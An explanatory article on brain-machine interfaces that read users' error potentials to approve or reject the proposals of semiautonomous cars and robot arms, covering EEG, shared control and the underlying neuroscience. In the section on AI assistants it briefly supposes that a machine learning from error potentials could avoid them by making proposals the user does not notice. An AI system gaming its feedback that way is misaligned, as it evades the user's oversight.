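# Brain signals as feedback for semiautonomous cars and robots: how a brain-machine interface can tell a machine that its user agrees or disagrees

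## What are brain-machine interfaces and shared control?

A brain-machine interface (BMI) measures brain activity and turns it into information a machine can use. Most BMIs carry commands. For example, the user imagines moving a hand, and a cursor or a wheelchair moves. Some researchers use the same equipment to collect judgements instead. The machine chooses an action while a person watches, and a computer estimates from the person's brain activity whether the choice looked right or wrong to them.

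A semiautonomous car approaches a junction and shows an arrow pointing left, but the driver wants to go right. Without her pressing or saying anything, her brain produces a response within a second of seeing the arrow that a correct arrow would not have produced, and electrodes on her scalp record it. Similarly, a robot arm might start to reach for one of two cups when the person watching wanted the other. In both cases the machine has made a proposal, an action that it announces or begins and that the person can accept or reject. The brain's involuntary response to a perceived mistake, whether the person's own or a machine's, is called the error potential (ErrP).

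### From brain activity to machine action

"Brain-computer interface" (BCI) means the same thing as BMI and is the more common name in the literature. Cantillo-Negrete, Rodríguez-García and colleagues (2026), in *Brain–Computer Interfaces for Cognitive Rehabilitation*, quote the current definition of the BCI Society, a professional body for the field. It requires a system to work in real time or nearly so and to produce "functionally useful outputs" that change how the brain interacts with its surroundings. The driver's reaction to the arrow meets this definition once it changes what the car does. The same review traces the earliest such system to 1964, when a patient of Grey Walter's, with electrodes implanted in the motor cortex, changed the slides on a screen using only brain activity.

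A BMI works in four steps. In the car example, electrodes first record the driver's brain activity. Software then extracts features from the recording, such as the voltage at a few electrodes at a few moments after the arrow appeared. Next, a decoder, a classifier trained on earlier recordings, labels these features "error" or "no error". Finally, the car keeps or drops the left turn based on the label.

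Electrodes inside the skull give the cleanest recordings, but they require surgery. Portillo-Lara, Tahirbegi and colleagues (2021) judge in *Mind the gap* that for everyday applications the surgical risk outweighs the better signal. Nearly all the work on judging a machine's actions therefore uses sensors outside the head. One such method, functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), shines light into the outer brain to measure changes in blood oxygen. These changes are slow, and a driver's response to an arrow before a junction must be read quickly, so the usual choice is electroencephalography.

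### What EEG measures

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The activity comes mostly from pyramidal neurons, a common type of cell in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. When one of these cells receives a signal from its neighbours, charged particles flow across its membrane, and the cell briefly becomes a tiny dipole, negative at one end and positive at the other. Pyramidal neurons lie side by side, at right angles to the surface of the cortex, so the dipoles of cells that are active together add up. A single cell's signal is far too weak to detect. Portillo-Lara and colleagues say that thousands of neurons must be active at the same moment, because the membranes around the brain, the skull and the scalp all weaken the signal. EEG equipment measures the difference in voltage between one electrode and a reference electrode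 elsewhere on the head.

EEG is valuable because it follows changes in brain activity almost as they happen, but its signal is very noisy. ERP Info's *Chapter 8 Lecture Notes*, teaching material on the method, list three sources of noise: brain activity unrelated to the event of interest; electrical signals from the eyes, muscles and skin; and interference from equipment in the room. A driver adds plenty of noise, because she blinks and turns her head to check the mirror while most of her brain is busy with traffic.

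The response to the arrow is somewhere in that recording. Researchers call such a response an event-related potential, which is a pattern of peaks and troughs in the EEG that a specific event causes after a roughly fixed delay. The error potential is one kind. Others follow a flash of light, a rare sound or the preparation of a hand movement.

### Why one response is hard to see

Event-related potentials are small. *How many trials does it take to get a significant ERP effect?* (Boudewyn, Luck and colleagues, 2017) examines the response that follows when people notice their own mistakes in a button-pressing task. The difference between wrong and right presses is typically 5 to 15 microvolts (millionths of a volt) at the scalp, which is large for an event-related potential. The EEG as a whole has an amplitude of 5 to 300 microvolts, according to *Source-level motion artifact suppression in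 wearable electrodes* (2026), so the background can easily hide the response on a single occasion.

The standard remedy is averaging. Suppose an experimenter repeats the same event N times and lines up the recordings at the moment of the event. The voltage on trial number i, at time t after the event, is

x_i(t) = s(t) + n_i(t)

where s is the response, the same every time, and n_i is the noise, different every time. In the average over all trials, s stays as it was. The noise is as often positive as negative, so it largely cancels, and its typical size shrinks by a factor of √N. Say the response is 10 microvolts and the noise typically 20 (numbers picked for easy arithmetic). On one trial the response is half the size of the noise. Over 16 trials the noise falls to 5 microvolts and the response stands at twice its size; over 100 trials, at five times. This is why the curves printed in papers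 on event-related potentials look so clean.

According to *Single-trial ERP Quantification Using Neural Networks* (2023), the calculation assumes that the brain responds in the same way on every trial and that the unrelated activity is random. Neither assumption holds exactly. For example, if the response comes a little earlier on some trials than on others, averaging spreads it over a longer time.

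Even with averaging, experimenters prefer to have many trials. Boudewyn and colleagues asked 40 students to indicate, 400 times each, which way the middle arrowhead in a row of five was pointing. They excluded eight students from the error analysis because each had fewer than 16 usable error trials. They then simulated smaller experiments by drawing trials and participants from the full set. The chance of detecting a small effect with few participants more than doubled when the number of error trials rose from 8 to 16.

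A BMI that reads reactions to proposals has to label each reaction from a single noisy stretch of EEG, and some of its labels will be wrong. The car at the junction cannot show the driver the same wrong arrow sixteen times and average her reactions before it turns. The robot has the same problem with its cup.

### Passive interfaces

Researchers also sort BMIs by what the user has to do. Lecture slides from SCCN, a neuroscience centre at the University of California, San Diego, reproduce definitions that Thorsten Zander and colleagues proposed in 2009. An active BMI uses brain activity that the user consciously controls, such as by imagining a hand movement. A reactive BMI uses the brain's response to an outside stimulus, and the user deliberately influences that response, for example by attending to one flashing letter on a screen and ignoring the rest. A passive BMI uses brain activity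 that the user does not produce for the purpose of control.

The car's BMI is passive rather than reactive, even though the driver's brain is responding to an outside stimulus, the arrow. A person using a reactive BMI to spell with flashing letters attends to a letter in order to select it, while the driver only sees the arrow and finds it wrong. Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy (2026), in *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration*, class the detection of error potentials as passive. They add that the user still has an active part in the interaction, because her engagement affects whether she perceives an error. If a driver is looking over her shoulder when the arrow appears, she won't react to it, and the BMI could easily register her inattention as agreement.

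Passive BMIs can also track slower states such as drowsiness or fatigue. Both uses fit the aim of a project that the Swiss technical university EPFL ran with the carmaker Nissan from 2010 to 2014. EPFL's researchers had already built wheelchairs that users steered with their brain activity. For the car, they chose instead to have the BMI monitor the driver's cognitive state, so that the car could adjust its assistance to the driver's intentions as well as to the road.

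### Shared control

In both running examples, the person and the machine each help decide what the machine does, which is shared control in the broad sense. In *Shared Control/Autonomy*, Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues (2026) place it between manual operation, where a person directs every movement, and full autonomy, where the machine works alone. They trace the term to NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in the early 1970s, where engineers wanted to operate robots in space. Signals arrived too late for direct steering, and the robots were not reliable enough to be left alone.

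In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank divided the range into ten levels, which Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, reprints. Six of them are enough to place the car:

| Level | Who decides | The car at the junction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The human takes every decision and action | The driver steers; the car offers no help |
| 4 | The computer suggests one option | The car shows an arrow; the driver makes the turn |
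| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves | The car shows an arrow and turns only after a yes |
| 6 | The computer gives the human limited time to veto | The car shows an arrow and turns unless it gets a no |
| 7 | The computer acts, then informs the human | The car turns, then reports the turn |
| 10 | The computer decides everything and ignores the human | The car turns as it sees fit |

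The arrangement in which the machine proposes an action and the user answers belongs at levels 5 and 6 of the scale. If a driver answers with a button, doing nothing withholds approval at level 5 and gives it at level 6. The difference is less clear with a brain signal, because the error potential marks disagreement, and agreement shows up mainly as its absence. Even a car that waits for approval therefore has to infer it from the lack of an error potential, though the designer can still choose the confidence the decoder must reach before the car goes ahead. The robot sits slightly higher, between levels 6 and 7, because it has already begun to move when the person reacts.

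Shneiderman reprints the scale to criticise it. A single line from human control to automation implies that more of one must mean less of the other, so he proposes two separate axes, which allow a design to score high on both. A car that plans and executes every turn but lets the driver reject any of them could score high on both, but it has high human control only if the decoder detects the driver's rejections. If the decoder misses a third of them, the driver has much less control than the design is meant to provide.

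Shared control also has narrower meanings. Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018), in *A topology of shared control systems*, found no single definition in use across fields and wrote their own, which requires human and machine to act on the task at the same time. This excludes traded control, in which human and machine take turns. For BMIs, it also excludes what the paper calls gating, in which one party's signal only lets the other take over. By this definition, a car shares control if it weighs the driver's reaction together with its own map and sensors to pick a turn, but not if it responds to an error potential by handing back the steering wheel. The looser sense is more useful here because experimenters have built both kinds of system. Abbink and colleagues also insist that a machine leave the human enough time to overrule it, which is why the arrow is shown before the junction.

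Brain signals are still an uncommon input in shared control. Hagenow and colleagues examined 195 papers on shared control from 2020 to 2024. Only 23 used physiological signals of any kind, while 54 used joysticks, keyboards or similar devices.

### Learning from the answer

A rejection can stop the robot's hand on its way to the wrong cup. It can also make the robot less likely to reach for that cup next time. For this, researchers mostly use reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a machine learns by trial and error. The machine's current situation is called the state, which here is the positions of the cups and the hand. An action is something the machine can do next, such as moving left or right. After an action, the machine receives a reward, a number that is higher for better results. Its policy is the rule that determines which action it takes in each state, and it learns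 by adjusting the policy to increase its total reward over time.

Usually a programmer writes the rule for the reward, or a sensor supplies the reward, for instance by detecting that the hand has closed around the right cup. But such a sensor can't detect which cup a person had in mind. The person's reaction carries that information, so an experimenter can base the reward on the decoder's label, setting it low after "error" and higher after "no error". Achanccaray and colleagues describe a robot that used this method to learn which action its user meant by each of several hand gestures, without being told any of the meanings beforehand.

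A reward of this kind is often wrong and carries little information. In the 13 studies that Achanccaray and colleagues reviewed, all done in laboratories, average detection accuracy ranged from 54 to 87.2 percent, and every misreading rewards a wrong action or penalises a right one. Even a correct reading gives the machine only one bit, yes or no. If the user rejects one of two cups on a table, the machine can infer that they want the other, but with ten cups, nine possibilities remain. The question for both cars and robots is how much a machine can learn from one unreliable bit about whether its user agrees.

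## How does reporting agreement differ from using the brain as a joystick?

To send a command through a BMI, a person has to produce brain activity that the decoder can recognise. She can imagine a movement, attend to one of several flashing or flickering targets on a screen, or have surgeons implant electrodes that pick up the movement she intends. These methods can convey more than a yes or a no, but they require more of the user.

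### Types of command interface

Imagined movement can control a machine because the brain's motor areas respond to it much as they do to real movement. When someone imagines moving the right hand, rhythms of roughly 8 to 30 cycles per second weaken over the left side of the brain and often strengthen over the right, according to Edelman, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*. A decoder can use this difference to tell "left" from "right". The user needs no screen and can send a command at any moment, but many people find the skill hard to learn. In *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues (2026) asked 30 people to each imagine left or right movements 96 times, for four seconds at a time. After this ten-minute calibration, the decoder told left from right in 59 percent of test trials, compared with the 50 percent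 expected from guessing.

Users need less practice with flickering targets. Each option on the screen flickers at its own rate, and when the user attends to one, brain activity at that rate grows stronger at the back of her head. Edelman and colleagues report that such systems can now distinguish more than 100 targets and are among the fastest that work without surgery. Douglas and colleagues note that the flicker can tire the eyes over long periods.

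A related method uses the P300, a brain response that appears when a rare event the user is waiting for happens. In the usual spelling program, the rows and columns of a 6 × 6 grid of letters flash in random order. The P300 follows flashes of the row and column that contain the letter the user is attending to, so the software can identify the letter.

Implanted electrodes give the most detailed control. Arrays in the motor cortex record from hundreds of sites, and a decoder continuously estimates the direction and speed of the movement the person intends. People with paralysis have used such implants to reach and grasp with robot arms. The user has to direct every approach and correction through the implant, as Li, Lee and colleagues point out in *NI-ACT* (2026), and decoding errors can add up. The technology is still experimental. In November 2026 the company Neuralink announced that US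 regulators had approved a pivotal trial of its implant, after work with more than 30 participants. Silverman notes in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that such a trial can support a later application to sell a device, but the implant remains unapproved.

### One car, two kinds of command

Göhring, Latotzky and colleagues (2012), in *Semi-Autonomous Car Control Using Brain Computer Interfaces*, tried two ways of commanding the same car. The car, MadeInGermany, was a Volkswagen Passat that the Free University of Berlin had fitted with laser scanners, radar, cameras and computer control of the steering, throttle and brakes. A test driver wore a commercial EEG headset with 16 sensors and trained its software to recognise up to four patterns. Users often produce these patterns by imagining different movements. The experiments took place at Tempelhof,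 a former airport in Berlin.

In the first application, "free drive", the four patterns meant left, right, faster and slower. Up to five times a second, a recognised pattern turned the steering wheel by about a tenth of a full turn or changed the target speed by 0.15 metres per second. An earlier version had allowed one large steering step per second, which made small corrections difficult. The driver controlled the car, but the computer stopped it if it was about to hit something or leave the test area.

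The car strayed far from its course. At 2 metres per second, when the driver controlled only the steering, its sideways distance from the intended line had a standard deviation of 1.9 metres. This rose to 2.8 metres when the driver also controlled the speed, and to 4.5 metres on a faster track at 5 metres per second, which is only 18 km/h. After someone told the driver which pattern to produce, the system took up to two seconds to recognise it in 26 percent of cases and between two and five seconds in another 36 percent. In five seconds, a car moving at 5 metres per second covers 25 metres. In 20 percent of cases, the system recognised the wrong pattern. The software needed retraining within an hour, and after 90 minutes the driver was getting tired.

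In the second application, BrainChooser, the car followed the lane and avoided obstacles by itself. At a junction, a recorded voice asked the passenger for a direction, and the passenger had about ten seconds to produce the pattern for left or right. Detections arrived irregularly and some were false, so the software kept a running total of the evidence for each pattern and chose the first to pass a threshold. It chose the intended direction in more than 90 percent of cases. The same headset could barely keep the car on its course in the first application but was good enough to choose a road in this one, though both results come from very little testing and may largely reflect one person's skill.

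BrainChooser resembles the car with the arrow in that the car drives and the person settles the direction. However, the BrainChooser passenger has to give a command. The car suggests nothing, so to go left the passenger has to decide on left, remember which mental pattern stands for it and keep producing that pattern until the total passes the threshold. If the passenger does nothing, the car gets no direction. In the car with the arrow, the computer has already picked left, and the driver's reaction to the arrow is involuntary. She could also reject the arrow deliberately, for instance by imagining a hand movement, but she would then be judging the suggestion with a command she has to learn to produce.

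### Comparing commands with judgements

| | Steering (free drive) | Choosing a road (BrainChooser) | Judging the car's arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who comes up with the action? | The driver | The passenger | The car |
| What must the person send? | Up to five small commands a second | One choice per junction | One yes or no per arrow |
| Is the signal deliberate? | Yes, throughout the drive | Yes, for several seconds | No, though she must see the arrow |
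| Who has to learn? | The driver, and the decoder | The passenger, and the decoder | The decoder, and possibly the car |
| When does the signal arrive? | Before the car turns | After the question, before the car has a route | After the car has shown its choice |
| What does a misreading cost? | A swerve, which later commands can correct | A wrong road | A good turn dropped or a bad one taken |

Choosing one of N equally likely options conveys log₂ N bits of information. Picking a letter from a grid of 36 therefore conveys 5.2 bits, while picking one of two roads conveys one bit, which is the most a yes-or-no answer can convey.

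Misreadings reduce these amounts. If both answers are equally common and the decoder reads each correctly with probability p, one answer conveys

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This comes to 0.53 bits at 90 percent accuracy, 0.19 at 75 percent and only 0.02 at the 59 percent that Douglas and colleagues measured for imagined movement. A command can therefore tell the machine less than a judgement does if the decoder often gets it wrong.

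Judgements are easier to locate in time than steering commands. A BMI for steering has to detect when the user is sending a command as well as which one, because she may be resting or thinking about something else. In the car with the arrow, the arrow appears at an exactly known time, so the decoder only has to examine the second or so that follows. But the user can't react until the car has made a choice.

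### Does the machine take over the learning?

Iturrate, Chavarriaga and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control*, argue that having the user judge a machine's actions shifts the burden of learning from the user to the machine. With a command BMI, the user has to learn to send everything the device needs, which limits how complicated the task can be. In the body, by contrast, the cortex supplies goals and starts movements, while the brainstem and spinal cord handle much of the detail. Iturrate and colleagues want a robotic limb to handle this detail by trying out movements and learning from the user's error potentials which ones were wrong.

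The case for reporting agreement rests on the error potential, which people produce without practice and which looks similar across tasks. A more complicated task should therefore require more learning from the robot but no new skill from the user. The decoder also only has to do better than chance, because the robot can learn from many reactions. In one experiment, twelve volunteers taught a cursor and two robot arms to reach targets this way. Daniela Rus of MIT, whose group used error potentials to correct a sorting robot, made the same point in Robohub's *Mind control* (2017): "the machine adapts to you, and not the other way around."

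The user doesn't have to learn a new mental skill, but reporting agreement still takes time and effort. Calibration took 25 minutes on average in the study by Iturrate and colleagues, compared with ten minutes in the study of imagined movement by Douglas and colleagues. Watching a machine closely is also tiring. When nine other people rated the workload on a standard 100-point questionnaire, the average was 28 for the cursor and 47 for the real robot arm.

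A more serious objection is that a "no" doesn't show the machine what to do instead, which matters more as the options multiply. The arms that the volunteers taught had at most four directions to choose from. If a robot has 100 ways to pick up a cup and proposes them one at a time in random order, it will need about 50 proposals on average to find the one the user wants, even with a perfect decoder. A user with flickering targets could pick the right one directly. The robot can shorten the search by presenting half of the remaining options as a group and asking whether the right one is among them. Seven answers are then enough. Andres Salazar-Gomez, who worked on the MIT study, suggested a similar series of two-way choices for spelling words. This only works if the options fall into groups that a person can judge at a glance.

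The machine must also have sensible options to propose. If every suggestion is bad, every reaction is "no" and the machine learns very little. Iturrate and colleagues gave their devices a small set of pre-programmed movements and left open whether the method would work for harder tasks. Robots can now get their options from other sources, such as human demonstrations. Douglas and colleagues trained simulated kitchen robots on 70 demonstrations of each task, and the robots succeeded in 78 percent of their attempts to pick up or put down an item. The user of such a robot only has to tell it whether it has chosen the right mug, because it doesn't need error potentials to learn how to hold one.

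Judgements also give no fine control. A driver who wants the car 20 centimetres further to the left can't convey that by disapproving of what it does. With EEG she loses little, because the driver of MadeInGermany could send five commands a second and still strayed metres from the line. The loss would be much greater with implants, which can guide an arm continuously. Iturrate and colleagues call their method complementary to command BMIs and propose combining the two.

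### Commands with an AI assistant

Most hybrid systems keep the command and have a computer do part of the work. An early example is a small wheeled robot with a camera and a screen, which Tonin, Carlson and colleagues (2011), in *Brain-Controlled Telepresence Robot by Motor-Disabled People*, let people drive by imagined movement. One imagined movement turned it left and another turned it right. Without a command it kept going forward, so users could rest on the straights. The software combined each new reading with the earlier ones:

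p_t = α q_t + (1 − α) p_{t−1}

Here q_t is the decoder's latest estimate of how likely each command is, p_t is the running estimate, and α determines how much q_t counts. The robot turned only when one command passed a threshold, and it steered around obstacles by itself. Two users with a muscle disease drove it from a clinic more than 100 km away. Excluding one path on which a user headed for the wrong place, they took 7 percent longer with the BMI than with buttons or keys, and four healthy users took 12 percent longer. This comparison favours the BMI because the robot avoided obstacles by itself only in the BMI runs.

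More recent assistants also infer what the user is trying to do. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes a system that decoded EEG into movements of a cursor or a robot arm. An AI "co-pilot" used a camera to track these movements, inferred the goal and helped the user reach it. All four participants were significantly faster with its help. One of them, who was paralysed from the waist down, used the arm to move four blocks in about six and a half minutes with the co-pilot, but couldn't complete the task without it. With the cursor, he hit targets at 3.9 times his unassisted rate and the others at 2.1 times theirs, according to the 2026 review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces: Converging Frontiers in Neural Signal Decoding and Flexible Bioelectronics Integration*.

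Faster results don't necessarily mean that the user has more control. Nagarajan (2026), in *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces*, points out that an arm may reach its target mainly because the AI steered it. To check this, researchers could keep the decoded brain signal the same and vary only the amount of assistance. Nagarajan also proposes that an assistant should act immediately when the user's intention is clear and little is at stake, and otherwise offer alternatives or ask for confirmation. The paper doesn't test this framework. It also warns that an assistant that keeps adapting to signs of success, such as quick acceptance, can drift away from what the user wants. Learning from error potentials carries a similar risk, since a machine could avoid them by making proposals that the user doesn't notice.

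Douglas and colleagues compared three levels of assistance. Their 30 healthy participants worked in pairs, and each pair used two simulated kitchen robots to fetch food and drink:

- With the least assistance, users steered the robot with their gaze, looked at an object to select it and chose an action by imagined movement. Two of the 15 pairs completed the task.
- At the middle level, the robot drove itself to whichever place the user looked at. Twelve pairs succeeded.
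- With full automation, users only chose a meal and a drink by imagined movement, and the robot did the rest. Ten pairs succeeded.

Participants generally preferred full automation, which took an average of 151 seconds, compared with 425 at the middle level. But it relied on the 59-percent decoder to choose the meal, and a mistake in that choice meant failure. The difference between ten and twelve pairs could easily be due to chance. The levels also differed in more than the amount of assistance, because users at the middle level selected objects with an eye tracker.

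This system also let the user judge the decoder's choice. The screen showed the chosen option in blue before the robot acted, and if the user clenched her jaw, the robot carried out the other option instead. The system recognised clenches with 96 percent accuracy, far better than it recognised imagined movements. The user was judging a proposal, but the proposal was only the computer's reading of her own command. Other researchers have used error potentials instead of jaw clenches to correct misread commands, which could help people who can't move their jaw reliably.

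Li and colleagues reduced the command to a single brain reading. They took readings from implants in the motor areas of monkeys that had reached in various directions, and used each one to select which of three cubes a simulated robot arm should pick up. The arm had learned from demonstrations how to approach and grasp a cube using its cameras. In 30 test scenes, it always reached for the intended cube, and it grasped the cube in 27. The researchers then replaced each reading with one from a reach in a different direction. In 16 scenes the new direction pointed to another cube, and the arm picked up that cube in 13 of them and nothing in the other three.

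A misread goal would have the same effect as these replacements. The arm would carry out the wrong grasp as smoothly as the right one, because the goal stays fixed for the whole attempt. Li and colleagues write that such a system needs a way for the user to revise the goal, which they leave to future work with people controlling the robot. An error potential could let the user do this if she sees the arm start towards the wrong cube and the decoder detects her reaction before the arm gets there.

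## What happens in the brain when a machine does something wrong?

When someone presses the wrong button in a hurry, a negative wave called the error-related negativity appears in the EEG near the top of the head. It starts as the hand muscles become active and peaks about 80 milliseconds later. Two research groups described it in the early 1990s. *The Neural Basis of Human Error Processing* (Holroyd and Coles, 2002) reviews experiments in which the wave was larger when the experimenters rewarded accuracy over speed. It was also larger when a person used both the wrong hand and the wrong finger than when only one of them was wrong.

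It took researchers another decade or so to show that when a machine makes a mistake, such as a car suggesting the wrong turn, the user's brain responds much as it does to the user's own mistakes.

### From one's own mistakes to the machine's

In 1997 Wolfgang Miltner and colleagues asked people to press a button when they thought one second had passed. The participants couldn't be sure of the result until a signal told them whether they had been close enough. A "wrong" signal evoked a negative wave about 250 milliseconds later, whether they saw, heard or felt the signal. Holroyd and Coles conclude that the process behind the wave is not part of making the mistake, because the button press was already over.

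In 2004, Hein van Schie and colleagues recorded brain signals from people watching someone else do a button-pressing task. The other person's mistakes evoked a negative wave in the observer that peaked 252 milliseconds after the press, according to the review *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces*. The wave was smaller than the one that followed a person's own mistakes.

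Gerwin Schalk and colleagues had already found error potentials in four people who were moving a cursor with a BMI. But when such a cursor goes the wrong way, the user may have imagined the movement badly or the decoder may have misread the brain signals. *You Are Wrong!* (Ferrez and Millán, 2005) removed this ambiguity by having people give their commands with ordinary keys. Three volunteers pressed left or right to send an imaginary robot to one side of a room, and a bar on the screen showed its progress. At each step, the system had a 20 percent chance of moving the robot the wrong way. These errors came from the interface, and they still evoked a negative peak about 270 milliseconds after the bar moved, clear in two of the three volunteers, and a positive peak between 350 and 450 milliseconds.

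Ferrez and Millán called this the interaction error potential. They trained a classifier to detect it in half a second of EEG from two electrodes. It recognised 80 percent of the wrong steps and 82 percent of the right ones, each from a single reaction. In 2008 they reported similar results from five people and a cursor that moved step by step towards a target. In another experiment that year, two people moved the cursor by imagining movements, and software moved it back whenever it detected an error potential. The share of wrong moves fell from about 30 percent to less than 9 percent, according to *Errare machinale est* (2014), a review from EPFL.

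The literature now names error potentials after the situation that evokes them. Pires, Castelo-Branco and colleagues (2022), in *Error-related potentials*, list four main types:

| Type | Whose mistake is it? | Example | Typical time of the negative peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | The person's, noticed at once | Pressing the wrong button in a hurry | 80 ms after the press |
| Feedback | The person's, learned of afterwards | Misjudging one second | 250 ms after the signal |
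| Observation | Another person's or a machine's | Watching a cursor move by itself | 250 ms after the movement |
| Interaction | The interface's, after a command | Pressing "left" and seeing the bar move right | 250 to 270 ms after the movement |

The driver at the junction has given no command, so her reaction to the arrow is an observation error potential, as is the reaction of a person watching a robot reach for a cup. This is a disadvantage for the decoder, because *Errare machinale est* reports that people tend to produce smaller error potentials when they only monitor a device than when they control it. In *Beyond passive observation*, participants watched a virtual hand move the wrong finger. The negative wave was larger than after correct movements, but the difference was not significant.

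In *Investigating multilevel cognitive processing within error-free and error-prone feedback conditions*, Pulferer, Guan and Müller-Putz (2024) recorded 26 people in pairs, with one steering a simulated car and the other watching the same screen. When the steering was real, activity near the front and top of the head differed between the driver and the watcher. A driver who lets the car steer takes on a role closer to the watcher's.

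### The shape of the response

Researchers who build BMIs usually plot the error potential as a difference. They average the EEG after wrong actions, average it after right actions and subtract:

d(t) = mean EEG after wrong actions − mean EEG after right actions

When a cursor moves the wrong way, this curve has a small positive peak at about 200 milliseconds, a larger negative one at 250 and a still larger positive one at 320, followed by a broad negative wave at around 450. The peaks are only a few microvolts high. They are strongest at the midline electrodes at the crown (Cz) and just in front of it (FCz). A later positive wave can appear further back on the head, and several studies link it to whether the person is aware of the error.

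The timing varies a good deal between experiments. In two studies in which people watched a simulated and a real robot, the difference curve had only a positive peak at 300 milliseconds and a negative one at 400. *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* compares many such results and finds no set of peaks that identifies any one type of error potential. A decoder therefore has to learn what the response looks like for a particular person and task, rather than just look for a dip at 250 milliseconds.

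Subtraction also keeps any other difference between right and wrong actions. If a cursor's mistakes always go to the left, for example, the eyes follow it there and their electrical activity appears in the curve. Experimenters can prevent this by balancing the directions of right and wrong movements. *Decoding Error-Related Potentials under Multisensory Feedback with Varying Congruency* (2026) found the familiar pattern at FCz, negative near 200 milliseconds and positive near 300. However, participants pressed a button only on error trials, so part of the difference may come from moving a finger.

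Errors also change the brain's rhythms. Theta activity, the part of the EEG that oscillates 4 to 8 times a second, grows stronger over the front and middle of the head, and then the faster beta rhythm weakens. Some of the theta increase is the error potential measured in another way, because a few slow peaks in a row look like a short stretch of theta. But an increase remains after researchers subtract the average response from each trial. The remaining theta activity doesn't show up in averaged curves because its peaks fall at different moments on each trial and cancel out.

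### The brain area and the learning theory

Most researchers trace the negative wave to the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, where the two halves of the brain face each other. Calculations from scalp voltages point there, but many different sources inside the head can produce the same voltages, so this evidence is weak by itself. Holroyd and Coles also cite brain scans showing that the region is more active when people make mistakes than when they respond correctly. They also cite recordings from electrodes inside the region in monkeys, in which some cells became active when an expected reward failed to arrive.

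Holroyd and Coles built their theory on the second of these findings and on research into dopamine, a chemical messenger that some midbrain cells send to the frontal cortex. Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded such cells while monkeys learned to press a lever when a light came on, in return for a reward. At first the cells fired when the reward arrived. Once the monkeys had learned the task, the cells fired at the light instead. If the experimenters then withheld the reward, the cells fired less than usual when it was due. The cells seemed to signal how much better or worse events were than predicted.

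Reinforcement learning uses a quantity that behaves in the same way, the temporal difference error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is the total future reward the learner expects in its current state s, r is the reward it receives on moving to the next state s′, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If δ is negative, things turned out worse than expected, and the learner becomes less likely to repeat what it did.

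In Holroyd and Coles's theory, a negative δ reaches the anterior cingulate cortex as a dip in dopamine. The dip releases cells there from inhibition, and their activity produces the negative wave on the scalp. The cingulate cortex also uses the signal to learn which of several competing parts of the brain should control the body during the task.

According to the theory, the wave comes at different times because it follows the earliest information that things are going worse than expected. After a slip of the finger, this information is available almost at once, but after someone tries to guess how long a second lasts, it arrives only with the feedback signal. At the junction, the theory predicts a response to the arrow itself, because seeing "left" lowers the driver's expectation of getting where she wants to go. This makes δ negative before the car turns, which is why a BMI could stop the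 turn in time.

### Surprise or disagreement?

The driver may disagree with the arrow, or she may just be surprised by it. Disagreement and surprise are hard to separate because errors are rare in most experiments. Ferrez and Millán's system moved the bar the wrong way on 20 percent of steps, so the wrong steps were both unwelcome and unusual. Unusual events also evoke brain responses, such as the P300 that brain-controlled spelling systems use.

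*EgoOddball* (2026), a paper on failure warnings for robots, treats rarity, violated expectation and task error as separate things. Some arithmetic shows how an experiment can pull them apart. Count a right action as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A person who has learned how often the machine errs expects a value somewhere in between, and the prediction error is the actual value minus the expected one:

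| Share of wrong actions | Expected value | Prediction error after a wrong action | Prediction error after a right action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 | −0.8 | +0.2 |
| 50% | 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 70% | 0.3 | −0.3 | +0.7 |

A response to surprise alone would depend on the size of the prediction error but not on its sign. *Spatiotemporal neural characterization of prediction error valence and surprise during reward learning* (Fouragnan, Queirazza and colleagues, 2017) draws this distinction. Right and wrong actions would evoke the same response when 50 percent of actions are wrong, and right actions would evoke the larger response when 70 percent are wrong. A response to disagreement alone would be equally strong in every row. The theory of Holroyd and Coles lies between these two. It predicts that wrong actions always evoke the negative wave, but that the wave gets weaker as wrong actions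 become more common.

BMI results fit this middle position. Ferrez and Millán raised the error rate to 50 percent, and Ricardo Chavarriaga and Millán used a rate of 40 percent with a cursor that people only watched. According to *Errare machinale est*, the error potentials looked similar to those at lower error rates but were smaller.

Pezzetta, Nicolardi, Tidoni and colleagues (2018), in *Error, rather than its probability, elicits specific electrocortical signatures*, made errors more common than successes. Participants sat in a room with images projected on its walls and saw a virtual body as if it were their own. Its arm reached for a glass 100 times, missing 70 times and succeeding 30 times. Every reach was identical for the first 700 milliseconds, and then the hand either closed on the glass or veered away. Pezzetta's doctoral thesis gives the results for the 23 people in the analysis.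 Just after the movement, the voltage at FCz was 1.8 microvolts for misses and 3.5 for successes. Theta activity rose by 7 percent after misses and fell by 8 percent after successes. The later positive wave was about the same for both.

This is good evidence that rarity alone doesn't cause the negative wave, but weaker evidence against violated expectations as the cause. Nobody told the participants how often the hand would miss, and people have spent their whole lives seeing hands close on the glasses they reach for. A miss could keep violating their expectations for 20 minutes even if it happened most of the time.

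Other experiments support the surprise explanation more directly. In *Surprise and Error* (Wessel, Danielmeier and colleagues, 2012), 19 people saw a triangle after each button press in a letter task. After some correct presses, they saw a silhouette of an everyday object instead, about as often as they made mistakes (13 percent of the time on average). The silhouettes were irrelevant to the task, but the EEG component that accounted for the response to errors also accounted for much of the response to silhouettes. Brain scans of a second group showed that errors and silhouettes activated the same part of the cingulate cortex. Wessel and colleagues argue that the reward theory may therefore be too narrow, and that this area responds whenever an action or its outcome violates expectations.

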